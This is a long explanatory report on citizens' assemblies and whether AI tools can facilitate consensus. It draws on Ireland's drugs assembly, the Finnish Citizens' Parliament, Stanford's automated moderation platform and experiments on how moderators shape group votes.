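# AI-facilitated consensus and the evidence from citizens' assemblies

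## How a citizens' assembly works and where AI can enter it

A citizens' assembly brings together usually about 40 to 150 ordinary people to study a public question over several days and vote on recommendations. Organisers choose the members by lottery so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region. Political scientists class assemblies as a type of mini-public, along with Deliberative Polls, in which members answer the same opinion survey before and after discussion but write no joint recommendations. The method has spread quickly. DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that promotes assemblies, cites an OECD count of 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023 in its *Assembling an Assembly Guide*. By 2026 the institute put the total above 1,000 in *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*.

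Practitioners now use AI models to transcribe, translate and summarise what members say, and developers have built systems that moderate a discussion or draft a statement for the group to endorse. Each of these systems does a job that people do in a human-run assembly, and how most of those jobs are done can affect the result.

### One assembly, from remit to reply

Ireland's 2023 assembly on drugs is a good example because the Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use (2024) documented its procedure in detail. An assembly's sponsor commissions it and receives its recommendations. Here the sponsor was the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. In February 2023 both houses resolved that the assembly would consider what changes in law, policy and operations could significantly reduce the harm that illicit drugs do. Their resolutions also set the number of members, the deadline and the voting rule, and let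 the Taoiseach (the prime minister) nominate the chair.

Before deliberation starts, the remit already limits what an assembly can consider. The public sent submissions on the therapeutic use of cannabis, psilocybin and other substances. The assembly judged the subject outside its remit, took no position and asked that the submissions go to the relevant authorities. Control over which questions, evidence and options come before a group is called agenda-setting power, and here parliament held most of it.

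Organisers then chose the members by lottery. They invited 20,000 households, according to drugsandalcohol.ie, and from the people who agreed to be considered they selected 99 who mirrored the country by age, gender, social class and region. Serving politicians and lobbyists could not take part. This two-stage draw is standard practice. Its well-known weakness is that young, rural and poor people accept the random invitations less often, as DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* acknowledges. The second draw corrects only for traits that organisers ask about, which may not include interest in politics or having free weekends.

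The members heard 130 speakers over six weekends. Who picks these speakers gets less attention than who picks the members, but matters as much. DemocracyNext recommends that the project team appoint a "content group" of experts with differing views to compile the reading and the list of witnesses, and that members be able to ask for more. In Ireland, the chair took advice from seven advisers, including an addiction researcher, a psychiatrist and a retired judge, and from a separate group of people with experience of drug use. Six members, drawn by lot from 26 volunteers, helped plan the meetings. The assembly's secretary proposed the work programme, and the members adopted it.

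Between presentations, the members talked at round tables, for almost 250 hours across all the tables. A private firm supplied the notetakers and the facilitators, who run a group's discussion by deciding who speaks next, what to ask and what to restate.

Before the last weekend, the secretariat turned the discussions into draft ballot papers on the issues that had emerged as the members' priorities, then collected comments and revised the drafts. At the meeting, the members amended the text and settled the final wording. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* describes a more common arrangement in which members write the recommendations themselves, and treats their final say over wording as essential in every case.

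The members voted by secret ballot, with a simple majority deciding, and adopted 36 recommendations, most of them by wide margins. But legalising cannabis lost by 38 votes to 39 to a "health-led" approach, under which possession stays illegal but police send people to health services first. *Citizens' assembly wants to improve Irish drug policy* reports that some members said afterwards they had not been clear what they were voting for. DemocracyNext advises requiring 75 to 80% support for a recommendation. Neither cannabis option would have passed under that rule, so the voting rule, which parliament had chosen in advance, determined whether the assembly made any recommendation on cannabis.

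The sponsor's reply was the last stage and took the longest. The resolutions required a parliamentary committee to consider the report and the government to answer every recommendation. The Irish Times (2024) observed that the assembly had a fair idea beforehand of what the government wanted, and that its main conclusion suited the cabinet. Even so, the committee backed decriminalisation of drugs for personal use only in June 2026, as Hosford reported in *Oireachtas committee backs decriminalisation of drugs for personal use* (2026). Within a week, senior figures in a governing party were ruling it out, according to The Irish Times' *Government unlikely to pursue drug decriminalisation proposals* (2026). The assembly had asked for a draft of a new national drugs strategy by June 2024, but ministers launched the strategy in 2026. In October, an editorial in The Irish Times (2026) called it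 a "fudge on decriminalisation" that moved policy a little closer to reality. What public authorities do with recommendations is called uptake, and improving how an assembly runs does not guarantee that they will act on what it recommends.

### Four things called consensus

People who write about assemblies and people who build AI for them use "consensus" for at least four outcomes. Unanimity means nobody dissents. A supermajority vote means support for a proposal passes a high threshold. A widely endorsed text is a group statement that most members are willing to put their names to. A narrowing of opinion means members' views end up closer together than they began.

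At the French convention on the end of life, more members approved the final report than supported its recommendation on assisted dying. According to the Convention Citoyenne sur la Fin de Vie, 184 people met for 27 days to consider whether the country's rules on dying were adequate. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La convention citoyenne donne son feu vert à l'ouverture du chantier* reports that 76% favoured opening access to assisted dying, while 92% approved the final report. If the same people took part in both votes, at least two-thirds of those who did not back assisted dying still approved a report that recommended it. A member can accept a text as a fair account of what the group concluded without agreeing with the conclusion. A high endorsement score for a statement, whether a person or a model wrote it, is therefore weak evidence that the members agree on the substance.

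Narrowing, in which members' views move closer together, needs no vote or agreed text. To measure it, researchers ask members to place themselves on a scale before and after deliberation, for example from 0 to 10, where anything above 5 means support. They then compare the spread of the answers, often using the standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the group's mean).

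| | Before | After | Standard deviation | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 3, 3, 7, 7 | falls from 5 to 2 | stays tied, 2–2 |
| Group B | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 10, 10 | rises from 1 to 2 | goes from 2–2 to 4–0 |

Members of Group A now disagree much less but still cannot reach a decision. Group B reached a unanimous decision even though its members' views moved further apart. A claim that a method "produces consensus" could be true of either group and false of the other, depending on whether "consensus" means closer views or a unanimous decision.

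### Legitimacy, deserved and perceived

"Legitimate" also has two senses. In one, an assembly is legitimate if it meets standards that can be defended by argument: a fair chance of selection, balanced evidence, organisers who are independent of the sponsor, and members who control the wording. The other is perceived legitimacy, which is how far people regard the process or decision as fair and acceptable. Surveys measure only perceived legitimacy. A sponsor could bias the list of speakers without members noticing, leaving them all satisfied, and the public may believe that an assembly was rigged even if it met every standard.

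Perceptions of an assembly also differ between its members, the wider public and officials. Members have sat through the process and mostly think well of it. The Irish assembly monitored its members' views throughout and reported excellent feedback on balance and fairness. The wider public has seen little beyond headlines, and judges an assembly by who took part, who paid and whether the result sounds sensible. Officials can act on the recommendations or shelve them, so their opinion of the process directly affects whether the recommendations are adopted.

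Losers' consent means that people who wanted a different decision still accept the one made as fair. It is harder to get than approval from people who got what they wanted, and it matters more because a public decision has to bind the losers too. In Ireland, the losers included the 38 assembly members who voted to legalise cannabis and the campaigners outside the assembly who wanted full decriminalisation. The members had at least argued their case in the assembly.

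An AI system might please one of these audiences and alienate another. Members may like a quick, well-written summary of their discussion, while citizens at home may be put off to hear that a machine wrote the recommendations. DemocracyNext compares this risk to electronic voting, where the technology exists but the obstacle is a lack of trust.

### Why anyone wants AI here

Human-run assemblies are expensive and small. Five Irish assemblies since 2016 cost more than €6.8 million in total, according to Mc Donagh's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal*. The first, on abortion and four other topics, cost more than €2 million. Annual spending ranged from nothing in 2015 to €1.5 million in 2017, according to figures in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2022). France paid for its end-of-life convention out of an annual participation budget of €4.2 million,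 according to the Assemblée nationale. DemocracyNext mentions a much cheaper example, a small local assembly in Brazil that cost 47,500 US dollars.

The Irish assemblies cost an average of about €1.4 million each, or nearly €14,000 per member for a body of 99. At that rate, having 1% of Ireland's roughly four million adults consider one question would cost around €550 million.

Time is a difficulty as well as money. If 99 people share one conversation for an hour, each can speak for about 36 seconds. At a table of eight, each gets seven and a half minutes, which is why assemblies split into tables. But tables need facilitators, and somebody has to merge the notes from all the tables. With 10,000 participants there would be 1,250 tables, and no secretariat could read and reconcile that many sets of notes over a weekend.

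James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the Deliberative Poll, described the problem as a trilemma. Democracies want mass participation, political equality and deliberation (people thinking an issue through together), but arrangements that secure two of these tend to lose the third. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each failure. An election gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't require them to deliberate. An online forum is open to all and may contain real argument, but organised groups and people with better access dominate it. A Deliberative Poll or an assembly gives a few people equal standing and time to think, but everyone else has only had an equal chance of being invited.

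The trilemma is an observation about practice, and no one has proved that the three goals are incompatible. It holds largely because facilitation and synthesis take skilled labour, which is scarce. That scarcity makes AI look attractive, because a model can be used at 1,250 tables at once and can process all the notes. Tessler and colleagues make this case, though they grant that the evidence for such tools is still thin. Several of them built the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes group statements from members' written opinions.

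AI does not reduce the time participants need, however, because a model can't learn about drug policy on their behalf. Ten thousand people would each still need their six weekends. If organisers shorten the process to fit more people in, they still face the trilemma, because they are giving up some deliberation for wider participation.

### Where a model can take over

Proposals for AI in assemblies cover the whole process, from choosing the question to publicising the result.

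| Stage | Who does the work in a human-run assembly | What a model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Sponsor and organisers frame the question | Sort public comments into themes for the agenda |
| Learning | Experts and organisers prepare the evidence | Simplify reading material, answer members' questions |
| Discussion | Facilitators run the tables, notetakers record them | Moderate, translate, raise objections nobody has voiced |
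| Drafting | Secretariat and members write the proposals | Merge notes from all tables, propose group statements |
| Follow-up | Organisers explain the outcome | Rewrite the results for different readers |

Four roles for AI matter most, because each can change what the members decide. A discussion facilitator allocates turns and prompts quiet members to speak. Stanford's online platform gives everyone in a small group the same speaking time and stops them when it runs out. DemocracyNext objects that some people need longer than others to make a point, and equal time is indeed only one idea of equality. An AI summariser condenses many contributions into a shorter text. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, an assembly of 40 people worked in seven languages, and each member received a summary in their own language at the end of the day, after a facilitator had checked it. A drafter of group statements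 proposes wording that members accept, amend or reject. A source of information answers questions when experts are unavailable, but it may give wrong or slanted answers that members have no particular reason to doubt.

None of these roles was neutral when people filled them. The Irish secretariat chose which themes became ballot questions, and facilitators chose what to restate. The fair comparison is therefore between a model and a fallible person in the same role.

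Some of an assembly's work can plainly be handed to AI. DemocracyNext sees almost no downside to automating transcription, translation and scheduling, because members lose no thinking that would have benefited them. It thinks using AI for a first-pass summary gives members a little less practice in return for speed or reach. It considers handing over facilitation, or the work of making sense of a discussion together, self-defeating because assemblies exist partly to make people better at those things. It proposes judging a tool by whether people keep the skill when the tool is gone, and cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading left people performing worse once they lost it. That result is suggestive, but it concerns individuals doing exercises, and DemocracyNext concedes that its reasoning about most deliberative tools isn't based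 on direct tests. As an institute that promotes assemblies, DemocracyNext also has reasons to value what members do together in person.

Still, the argument clarifies what the evidence needs to establish. If an assembly is valuable because it produces sound recommendations, using a model that helps produce equally sound ones sacrifices none of that value. But if the value comes from members changing their minds for good reasons, or from losers accepting defeat because they were heard, some of it may depend on people doing the listening and drafting themselves.

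AI facilitation also raises a problem of control. A dozen human facilitators have different habits, which partly cancel out, and members can argue with them. A single model with one set of instructions brings the same tendencies to every table. These may cause steering, which is a shift in the group's decision that comes from the facilitator or summariser and not from the members' own exchange. The shift can then go in the same direction at every table, and few people in the room will be in a position to notice. Someone also has to write the instructions and pick the model, often from the few companies that supply the leading ones. Which benefits of an assembly depend on people doing the work themselves, and who gains control when a model does it for them?

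## What taking part does to people's opinions, with and without human moderators

People who take part in a mini-public usually change their views on its subject and learn more about it. Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs found this in a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 100 quantitative studies published between 1980 and 2020. They also found that members reason better afterwards, hold more positive political attitudes and are more confident in their own ability to understand and take part in politics (internal efficacy). They had too few studies of referendums and other participatory processes to draw firm conclusions about them.

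Of these findings, opinion change and learning are the best supported. The evidence on political confidence is less settled. In *The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues*, Backström, Grönlund and colleagues use "civic virtues" to mean the skills and willingness to take part in politics. They describe research on these virtues as somewhat mixed and less robust than research on opinions. One difficulty is that people who volunteer for an assembly may differ from people who don't, so simply comparing the two groups can mislead.

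Lisbon's citizens' assembly chose its participants at random. *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes* treats this selection as a natural experiment, comparing participants with other people and with their own earlier answers. Two full days in the assembly raised people's knowledge, the importance they attached to the issues discussed, and their external efficacy, which is the belief that government responds to people like them. But the study found no evidence that participants came to trust institutions more or to recognise how hard it is to make policy. A sponsor who commissions an assembly mainly to rebuild trust is therefore counting on one of the less certain effects.

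### A national poll with a control group

America in One Room: Climate and Energy, a 2021 Deliberative Poll, gives a good idea of how much taking part can change people's opinions. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited a nationally representative sample of 962 people to deliberate and a second sample of 661 who only filled in the questionnaires. Both samples answered essentially the same questions in early August and again in late September. In between, the deliberators read briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, talked by video in 104 small groups and put questions to balanced panels.

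The deliberators' answers changed significantly on 66 of the 72 policy questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. On many proposals, Republican support rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more supportive of a new generation of nuclear power plants. But most Republicans remained wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and natural gas.

Fishkin and colleagues then looked at the 27 most divisive questions, those on which at least 15% of each party's supporters had started at opposite ends of the scale. They averaged each person's answers into a score from 0 (most favourable to climate action) to 10 (least favourable). The control group's scores hardly changed, while the deliberators' answers changed significantly relative to the control group's on 22 of the 27 questions. Both groups lived through the same news, so it can't explain the difference.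 Existing differences between the groups remain a possible, though weaker, explanation, because the deliberators had agreed to give up a weekend to talk about climate policy, and weighting the samples to match on traits such as age and education may not remove every difference associated with that willingness.

Republicans also accounted for most of the movement. Fishkin and colleagues call it depolarisation, which they define as the two parties' average positions moving closer together, and this can happen when only one party moves. People who had started just left of centre moved further left.

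Agreement with four factual statements about climate change rose most among the people who had started out most opposed to climate action, and those whose beliefs and worries changed more also changed their policy views more. This could be learning, since better information will move one side further if that side starts out less inclined to accept well-established facts. But slanted briefing materials would produce much the same pattern. The survey results alone can't show which explanation is right, so somebody has to check the materials.

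Averages also don't show whether members changed places with one another. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, propose measuring this with Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, and apply it to two large online Deliberative Polls spanning 32 countries. τ is the number of pairs of members that stay in the same order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, three members might start at 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale. If they finish at 1, 4 and 7, no pair has swapped, so τ is 1. If they finish at 4, 1 and 7, the average and spread are the same, but one of the three pairs has swapped, so τ is only a third.

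If everybody absorbed the same briefing in the same way, one would expect their opinions to shift in parallel. A change in how members rank relative to one another can mean that they responded differently to the same event, perhaps because they weighed the arguments for themselves. It can also mean that some of them answered the survey carelessly, since random errors change the ranking too.

### Information, reflection, talk and pressure

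A person in a mini-public receives information, has time to reflect, hears other people's arguments and may feel pressure to fit in. Comparing deliberators with people who did nothing measures the combined effect of all four. The separate effects matter for automation because a model can easily explain a briefing pack to someone alone at home, but that person would miss any benefit that comes from talking to other citizens.

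To separate talk from private reflection, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (2023), ran a field experiment on immigration reform with constituents of two US senators. They randomly assigned people to one of three conditions and analysed 402 of them:

- 198 discussed the issue in moderated online groups of two to nine people, typing their contributions, for 45 minutes to an hour.
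- 102 went through the same videos, policy options and trade-offs alone, in a questionnaire that made it hard to rush.
- 102 had access to the same material but could skip it.

The researchers asked everyone 41 questions afterwards, covering nine kinds of benefit, and put the answers on a common scale. Compared with people who could skip the material, those who reflected alone scored 3.3 percentage points higher overall and those who talked in a short text chat scored 5.8 points higher. The difference between talking and reflecting is statistically significant.

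Compared with solitary reflection, discussion mostly gives people a better experience. People who talked were more satisfied with the session (a gain of 10 points, against 4 for solitary reflection), more enthusiastic about the issue (9 against 3) and more likely to report having changed their minds or understood the other side (9 against 5). Solitary reflection increased factual knowledge more, by 7 points against 4, though that difference could be due to chance. Trust in government, internal efficacy and external efficacy did not differ significantly between the two groups. Neither activity made people less angry.

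These effects come from less than an hour of typing, whereas an assembly lasts for days. Having to turn up at a set time also puts some people off, so the researchers reweighted the groups to make them comparable. Still, the pattern fits two older findings that Minozzi and colleagues cite. Goodin and Niemeyer found that attitudes in a citizens' jury (a small mini-public) changed most while the jurors were taking in information, before they began deliberating together. Esterling, Neblo and Lazer found that preparation accounted for most of what people learned from online meetings with politicians. Much of the learning that organisers credit to discussion probably comes from preparing for it.

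Discussion can also do harm by making opinions more extreme. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarisation", people who already lean one way push each other further in that direction when they talk. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) tested this at a one-day event on the US federal budget in June 2010. Nearly 3,000 people met in 19 cities. The organisers seated them at random at tables of about ten, so by chance some tables leaned left, some leaned right and some were mixed. If people at left-leaning tables ended the day further left than similar people elsewhere, their tablemates must have caused the difference.

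Survey answers are noisy, however, and a person may tick 6 in the morning and 7 in the afternoon without having changed their mind. Esterling and colleagues therefore split each change into parts:

O₁ = β₀ + β₁O₀ + β₂θ₀ + Δθ + Δζ + ε

Here O₀ and O₁ are a person's answers to one policy question before and after the event, and θ₀ is the person's starting position on a general left–right scale. Δθ is the change in that position, Δζ is a change of view on the policy that the left–right position does not explain, and ε is random error. The β terms allow for people using the answer scale differently the second time. Only Δθ and Δζ count as persuasion. The researchers then examined how both depended on who else sat at the table.

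Esterling and colleagues found persuasion of both kinds and a pattern that did not fit the law of group polarisation. Participants who thought their table's discussion was well informed were the most likely to accept policies that went against their initial leanings, which is roughly what advocates of deliberation hope for. The result depends on the statistical model. When the researchers applied the standard method to the raw answers, the make-up of the table had a significant effect on only two of six policy questions, and neither effect remained significant after they corrected for testing six questions. They attributed this to noise in the answers. The participants were also recruited through local organisations rather than by lottery, so they may have been unusually willing to listen.

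The remaining worry is that people defer to those with more education or status. In *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, Kim (2025) analysed 9,810 speeches by 664 young Americans at a two-day online Deliberative Poll in 2021. Men spoke for 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second, after allowing for race and education. White members and members with more education than a typical undergraduate also spoke for longer. On the first day, 61 of 589 people never spoke, and people with less education were more likely to stay silent.

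Although advantaged members talked more, their opinions did not necessarily influence the others. Kim checked whether each group's average opinion moved towards the view its advantaged members had held beforehand, and whether individuals shifted towards the most vocal quarter of their group. The result is somewhat reassuring, but most of the sample was recruited from colleges by convenience, and students differ less in status than a group that includes a surgeon and a school leaver.

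No human moderated these discussions. They ran on Stanford's platform, which limits the length of each turn. The limit is the same for everyone, but members who ask for more turns still get more time, and the number of turns a member took in a day ranged from none to 37. Much of the usual inequality in speaking time therefore remained.

### Three ways of running the same discussion

The 104 American groups that discussed climate policy had no human moderator either. The Stanford platform queues speakers, gives each one 45 seconds, prompts people who have been silent and steps in when someone uses uncivil language. It takes the group through the list of proposals and asks members to vote on whether they have covered the arguments and are ready to move on. So large opinion changes can happen without a human moderator, but it would take an experiment that varies the moderator to find out whether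 they would have been larger with one.

Researchers in Finland held a "Citizens' Parliament" in November 2023. According to the official report, *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024), they invited 30,000 randomly chosen people, 2,333 accepted, and the 671 who took part resembled the population fairly well. The organisers drew lots to assign 237 people to video discussions on the Stanford platform with its automated moderator, 234 to video discussions on Zoom with a human moderator, and 200 to face-to-face discussions with a human moderator in a Helsinki hotel.

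The organisers kept everything else as similar as they could. All participants received the same information pack, spent one weekend in groups of about ten, and questioned panels of a neutral expert, a supporter and an opponent. They discussed four citizens' initiatives, proposals that had each gathered the 50,000 signatures needed to reach the Finnish parliament. The same people moderated online and in the hotel. They were trained to stay neutral and to intervene only if the discussion dried up or if somebody dominated, stayed silent or was disrespectful, so the study compared an algorithm with deliberately restrained human moderators.

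Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues set out the study's design in a conference abstract, *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, and hypothesised that opinions and knowledge would change equally in all three settings. Herne and Grönlund report broadly this result in a later conference abstract with the same title. Participants learned in every setting, and their opinions moved in the same direction and became less polarised, with only slight differences in degree. Herne and Grönlund conclude that overall the mode of deliberation did not affect the outcomes.

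The averages that Jäske (2024) presented in *Demokratiateemaryhmä* two months after the event suggest that conclusion is a little too simple. Participants rated each proposal from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree).

| | Automated, online | Human, online | Human, face to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a trial of drug consumption rooms | 5.5 → 6.2 | 5.4 → 5.9 | 5.7 → 6.7 |
| Legalise cannabis | 4.1 → 5.4 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 4.1 → 5.6 |
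| Keep fuel prices reasonable | 7.5 → 7.1 | 7.3 → 5.9 | 7.0 → 5.2 |
| Abolish the diesel tax | 6.2 → 5.5 | 6.2 → 5.0 | 6.0 → 4.2 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 31% → 51% | 32% → 58% | 30% → 54% |

On the two drug questions, opinions shifted slightly more in the groups with an automated moderator than in the online groups with a human one. On fuel prices, they shifted only 0.4 points with the automated moderator, compared with 1.4 online with a human and 1.8 face to face. Jäske singles out this result as an exception. Across all four proposals, the average shift was about 0.8 points with the automated moderator, 1.0 online with a human and 1.5 face to face.

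These figures were preliminary, and some of the gaps may be due to chance. There were only about twenty groups in each setting, and people in the same group influence one another, so the experiment contains less independent evidence than 671 people would suggest. A study of this size could also easily miss a real difference, which matters because the researchers' hypothesis was that there would be none. The finding that opinions moved in the same direction is well supported, but the claim that the mode made no difference is not, at least for fuel prices.

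A bigger shift is also not necessarily a better one. Participants may have moved further in the hotel because they understood the issue better, or because it is harder to resist the views of people they had spent time with in person. The fuel questions were technical, and Jäske notes that people found them harder to discuss than drugs. Perhaps a human moderator helps most when a group is stuck on a difficult subject. Nobody has tested that explanation, and the automated and human-led online groups also used different software, so the moderator may not fully explain the difference.

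The knowledge scores also suggest that learning depends heavily on the materials. On the six quiz questions that the information pack answered, the share of correct answers rose by an average of 29 percentage points, according to figures in the report by Grönlund and colleagues. On the two questions it did not answer, the share rose by 13 points. The comparison is rough because the questions differed in difficulty. But if most of the learning comes from reading and listening to experts, that would help explain why changing the moderator had little effect on it.

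How people felt about the discussion did depend on the moderator. Of the participants who met face to face, 95% were very or fairly satisfied with the event, compared with 93% of those online with a human moderator and 83% of those with the automated one. The difference is statistically significant. Jäske reports that people in the automated groups were the least likely to feel that they had been heard, had played an important part or dared to say what they really thought. They also gave their moderator the lowest rating for even-handedness, even though it applied the same rules to everybody. And they thought that members of their group gave weaker reasons for their opinions.

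All of these ratings were high. Across the three settings, participants rated their group's atmosphere at 9.2 out of 10, and the statement that they had felt pressure to agree with others at only 2.1. But the organisers' public remarks were more positive than the full results. Lovio, in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, quotes Grönlund as saying that the setting did not seem to affect participants' experience significantly, and the later report shows that it did. Fishkin and colleagues state that participants rate the platform as highly as human moderators or higher, but they are comparing separate projects with different people and topics. The Finnish lottery allows a fairer comparison, and there the ratings were higher with human moderators.

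Meeting online is probably not what put people off, since those who talked on Zoom with a human moderator were nearly as satisfied as those in the hotel. Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* reports a similar result from 36 British workshops on AI in public services, held between July and November 2025, half online and half in person. The organisers assigned the 280 participants to a format at random, and the same team of human facilitators ran both. Attitudes shifted by a similar amount in each, about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and participants rated the discussion equally highly. Only enjoyment differed, at 9.26 out of 10 in person and 8.75 online. Nesta, a research foundation, offers the online platform that it tested. The workshops also lasted only three and a half hours, so they provide little evidence about the effects of meeting over several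 weekends.

Public authorities also have to consider cost. Herne told Lovio that automated online discussion is considerably cheaper and therefore a viable way to involve people. On the Finnish evidence, an authority that wants informed opinions from thousands of people could use it with little loss in participants' knowledge. However, about one participant in six was less than fairly satisfied, compared with one in twenty of those who met face to face.

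### Votes a year later

Effects that fade within a month would be of limited use to a democracy. Fishkin and colleagues returned to both of their American samples in October 2022, about a year after the climate discussions and shortly before the midterm elections. They asked which party people wanted to control Congress, looking for what they call deliberative voters, people whose considered views on policy guide their votes.

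Among deliberators, the importance people attached to climate change was strongly related to which party they preferred, while in the control group the two were almost unrelated. Of those who named climate as the most important issue, deliberators were about 10% more likely than the control group to favour Democratic control, and of those who thought it unimportant, deliberators were 23% less likely to. The researchers ran the same test on crime and democracy, which the groups had not discussed, and found that deliberation made no difference. They conclude that a weekend of automated discussion can connect people's policy priorities to their votes a year later.

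The researchers measured people's views on the importance of climate after the deliberation, which may have changed those views. Someone who still considers climate unimportant after a weekend of studying it is likely to be a firmer sceptic than someone in the control group who has hardly thought about it. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from this sorting rather than from a change in how people decide to vote. Taking part had no strong effect on party preference apart from its link with climate importance, and the study relied on what people said in a survey, not on how they voted. Still, the contrast with crime and democracy would be hard to explain if the discussions had no effect.

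All of this evidence concerns a narrow kind of automation. The Stanford platform only manages turns and moves the group along an agenda. A language model can also restate what a member said, tell a group what it seems to agree on, or offer its own arguments, and each of these gives it influence over the content of the discussion. Opinions also shifted among users of the Habermas Machine, but that system drafts statements and does not run a conversation. A moderator that took sides would be different again. An authority that cites the Finnish results in support of a chatbot facilitator is relying on evidence about a different kind of product.

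### Would automation cost people their practice?

Opinions and quiz scores may be the wrong things to measure. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) give DemocracyNext's full case against automating too much. They compare the capacities that assemblies exercise to muscles, which weaken without use, and name seven: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability (being willing to share feelings and put up with conflict), collaboration, imagination and facilitation.

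They divide AI tools into those that strengthen a capacity and those that substitute for it, a distinction borrowed from the complexity scientist David Krakauer. Live translation strengthens dialogue by helping people talk to each other, while a chatbot that writes a member's contribution substitutes for it. The same tool can do either, depending on how organisers use it. A machine summary that the group corrects is a starting point for joint work, but one that organisers present to members as "what you said" replaces that work. AI moderators that decide who speaks when and enforce rigid time limits count as substitutes, which fairly describes the platform in the American and Finnish polls.

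The argument requires that mini-publics build people's capacities, and that these gains come from practising with other people. The meta-analysis by Theuwis and colleagues supports the first claim, as it found gains in reasoning skills and internal efficacy. Support for the second is thin, because in the experiment by Minozzi and colleagues talking did no more for efficacy than thinking alone. But that experiment used an hour of text chat, which is a poor test of what six weekends in an assembly would do.

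Finally, automation has to reduce the gains, and the Finnish results don't settle whether it does. Participants learned about as much on the automated platform as with a human, and they changed their opinions in the same direction. But they also reported weaker reason-giving, less courage to speak frankly and less sense of being heard, which are close to what Chwalisz and colleagues mean by reasoning, vulnerability and dialogue. If people practise these things less in an automated discussion, they may well get less out of it in the long run, but lower ratings for one weekend don't establish a long-term loss.

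The argument also applies to professional human facilitators, who draw out quiet members, calm arguments and sum up, all of which members could have learned to do themselves. On the Stanford platform, members vote on whether they have covered a proposal properly, which a human facilitator would often decide for them. Chwalisz and colleagues count facilitation among the capacities that citizens should develop, and by that standard the platform may be better than a skilled human facilitator because it may leave members more of this work to do.

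They hypothesize that decisions are more rigorous and trustworthy when the process exercises people's capacities, and they call for research into how different designs affect those capacities. Backström and colleagues have planned the nearest thing to a direct test, comparing changes in efficacy, trust and perspective-taking across the three Finnish settings, but their abstract gives no results. Surveys of this kind would record how capable people feel, so to find out how capable they are, researchers would have to bring members back some weeks later and watch them talk with people they disagree with, without a human or AI moderator.

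## How human and AI facilitators shape what a group decides

Unlike the automated moderator in the American and Finnish polls, a language model can choose who speaks in a live discussion, ask questions, restate what people have said and close a topic, just as a human facilitator can. Each of these actions can change what a group decides, even if the facilitator never expresses an opinion.

### Influence without an opinion

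Suppose eight people are discussing whether their city should open a drug consumption room, where people take illegal drugs under medical supervision. Three are in favour, three are against and two are undecided. The facilitator takes speakers in the order they raise their hands, and the opponents happen to be quicker. The undecided members then hear three objections before any argument in favour, and by then one of the supporters may have given up on speaking. If the facilitator had started with the quiet members, the undecided members could easily have heard the arguments in favour first.

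Questions can have a similar effect. Asking "What would make this acceptable to the neighbours?" presupposes that the room will open and invites people to name conditions, while asking "What worries you about it?" invites objections. Both are open questions that a well-trained facilitator might ask in good faith.

A facilitator's influence is harder to notice when they restate what a member said. A member might talk for two minutes about a brother's overdose, needles in the park and the cost of ambulances. If the facilitator replies, "So cost is a concern for you", the next speaker will probably talk about cost, because the group has heard that concern twice and the others only once.

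Facilitators also influence the decision by choosing when to close a topic. If a group is gradually moving from no to yes, stopping after 20 minutes gives a no where another 20 minutes would have given a yes. Facilitators who move on as soon as people seem to agree will favour whichever view was ahead early.

Every facilitator has to make these choices, and organisers pay for facilitators who make them well. An effect on the decision is therefore not necessarily steering. If a facilitator invites a quiet nurse to speak and her account changes the other members' minds, the change came from the members' own exchange. It is steering if they change their minds because the facilitator kept repeating one proposal. Experiments that compare groups with and without a facilitator usually measure both effects together.

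### Moderators who took sides

In autumn 2007, 107 students on a politics course at Yale voted on their own coursework without knowing that the votes were part of an experiment (Spada and Vreeland, 2013, *Who Moderates the Moderators?*). The class met in 24 groups of about five, each moderated by a graduate student. The groups discussed each of two questions for 15 minutes and then voted by secret ballot, with the majority's choice binding on the whole class. One question was whether to write three short papers or one short and one long. The other was whether to have a single final exam or a midterm and a smaller final.

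For each discussion, the researchers drew lots to decide whether the moderator would stay neutral or favour one of the options. Moderators who took a side read out three short scripted arguments, at the beginning, middle and end, and could nod or shake their heads while students were talking. Neutral moderators read out neutral text instead.

In groups with a neutral moderator, 83% of students voted for three short papers over one long one. Support was 14 percentage points higher when the moderator argued for the short papers, and about 20 points lower when the moderator argued for the long one. On exams, 94% of students with a neutral moderator wanted the midterm. Moderators who argued for the single final exam cut that support by about 20 points, and nobody voted for the single exam when the moderator argued for the midterm.

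These figures partly reflect how lopsided opinion was at the start. Since 83% already wanted short papers, a moderator on that side could gain at most 17 points. The actual gain of 14 points was only weakly significant, and it shrank to 7 points, which could be due to chance, once the researchers allowed for what students had wanted beforehand. The shifts towards the less popular options were more robust. The popular option still won comfortably in both cases, but a much smaller shift would have changed the result of a vote as close as the Irish one on cannabis.

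Spada and Vreeland probably overstate the statistical significance of their results. They analysed the 107 students as separate cases, but the moderators' scripts applied to whole groups, whose members then influenced each other, and there were only 24 groups.

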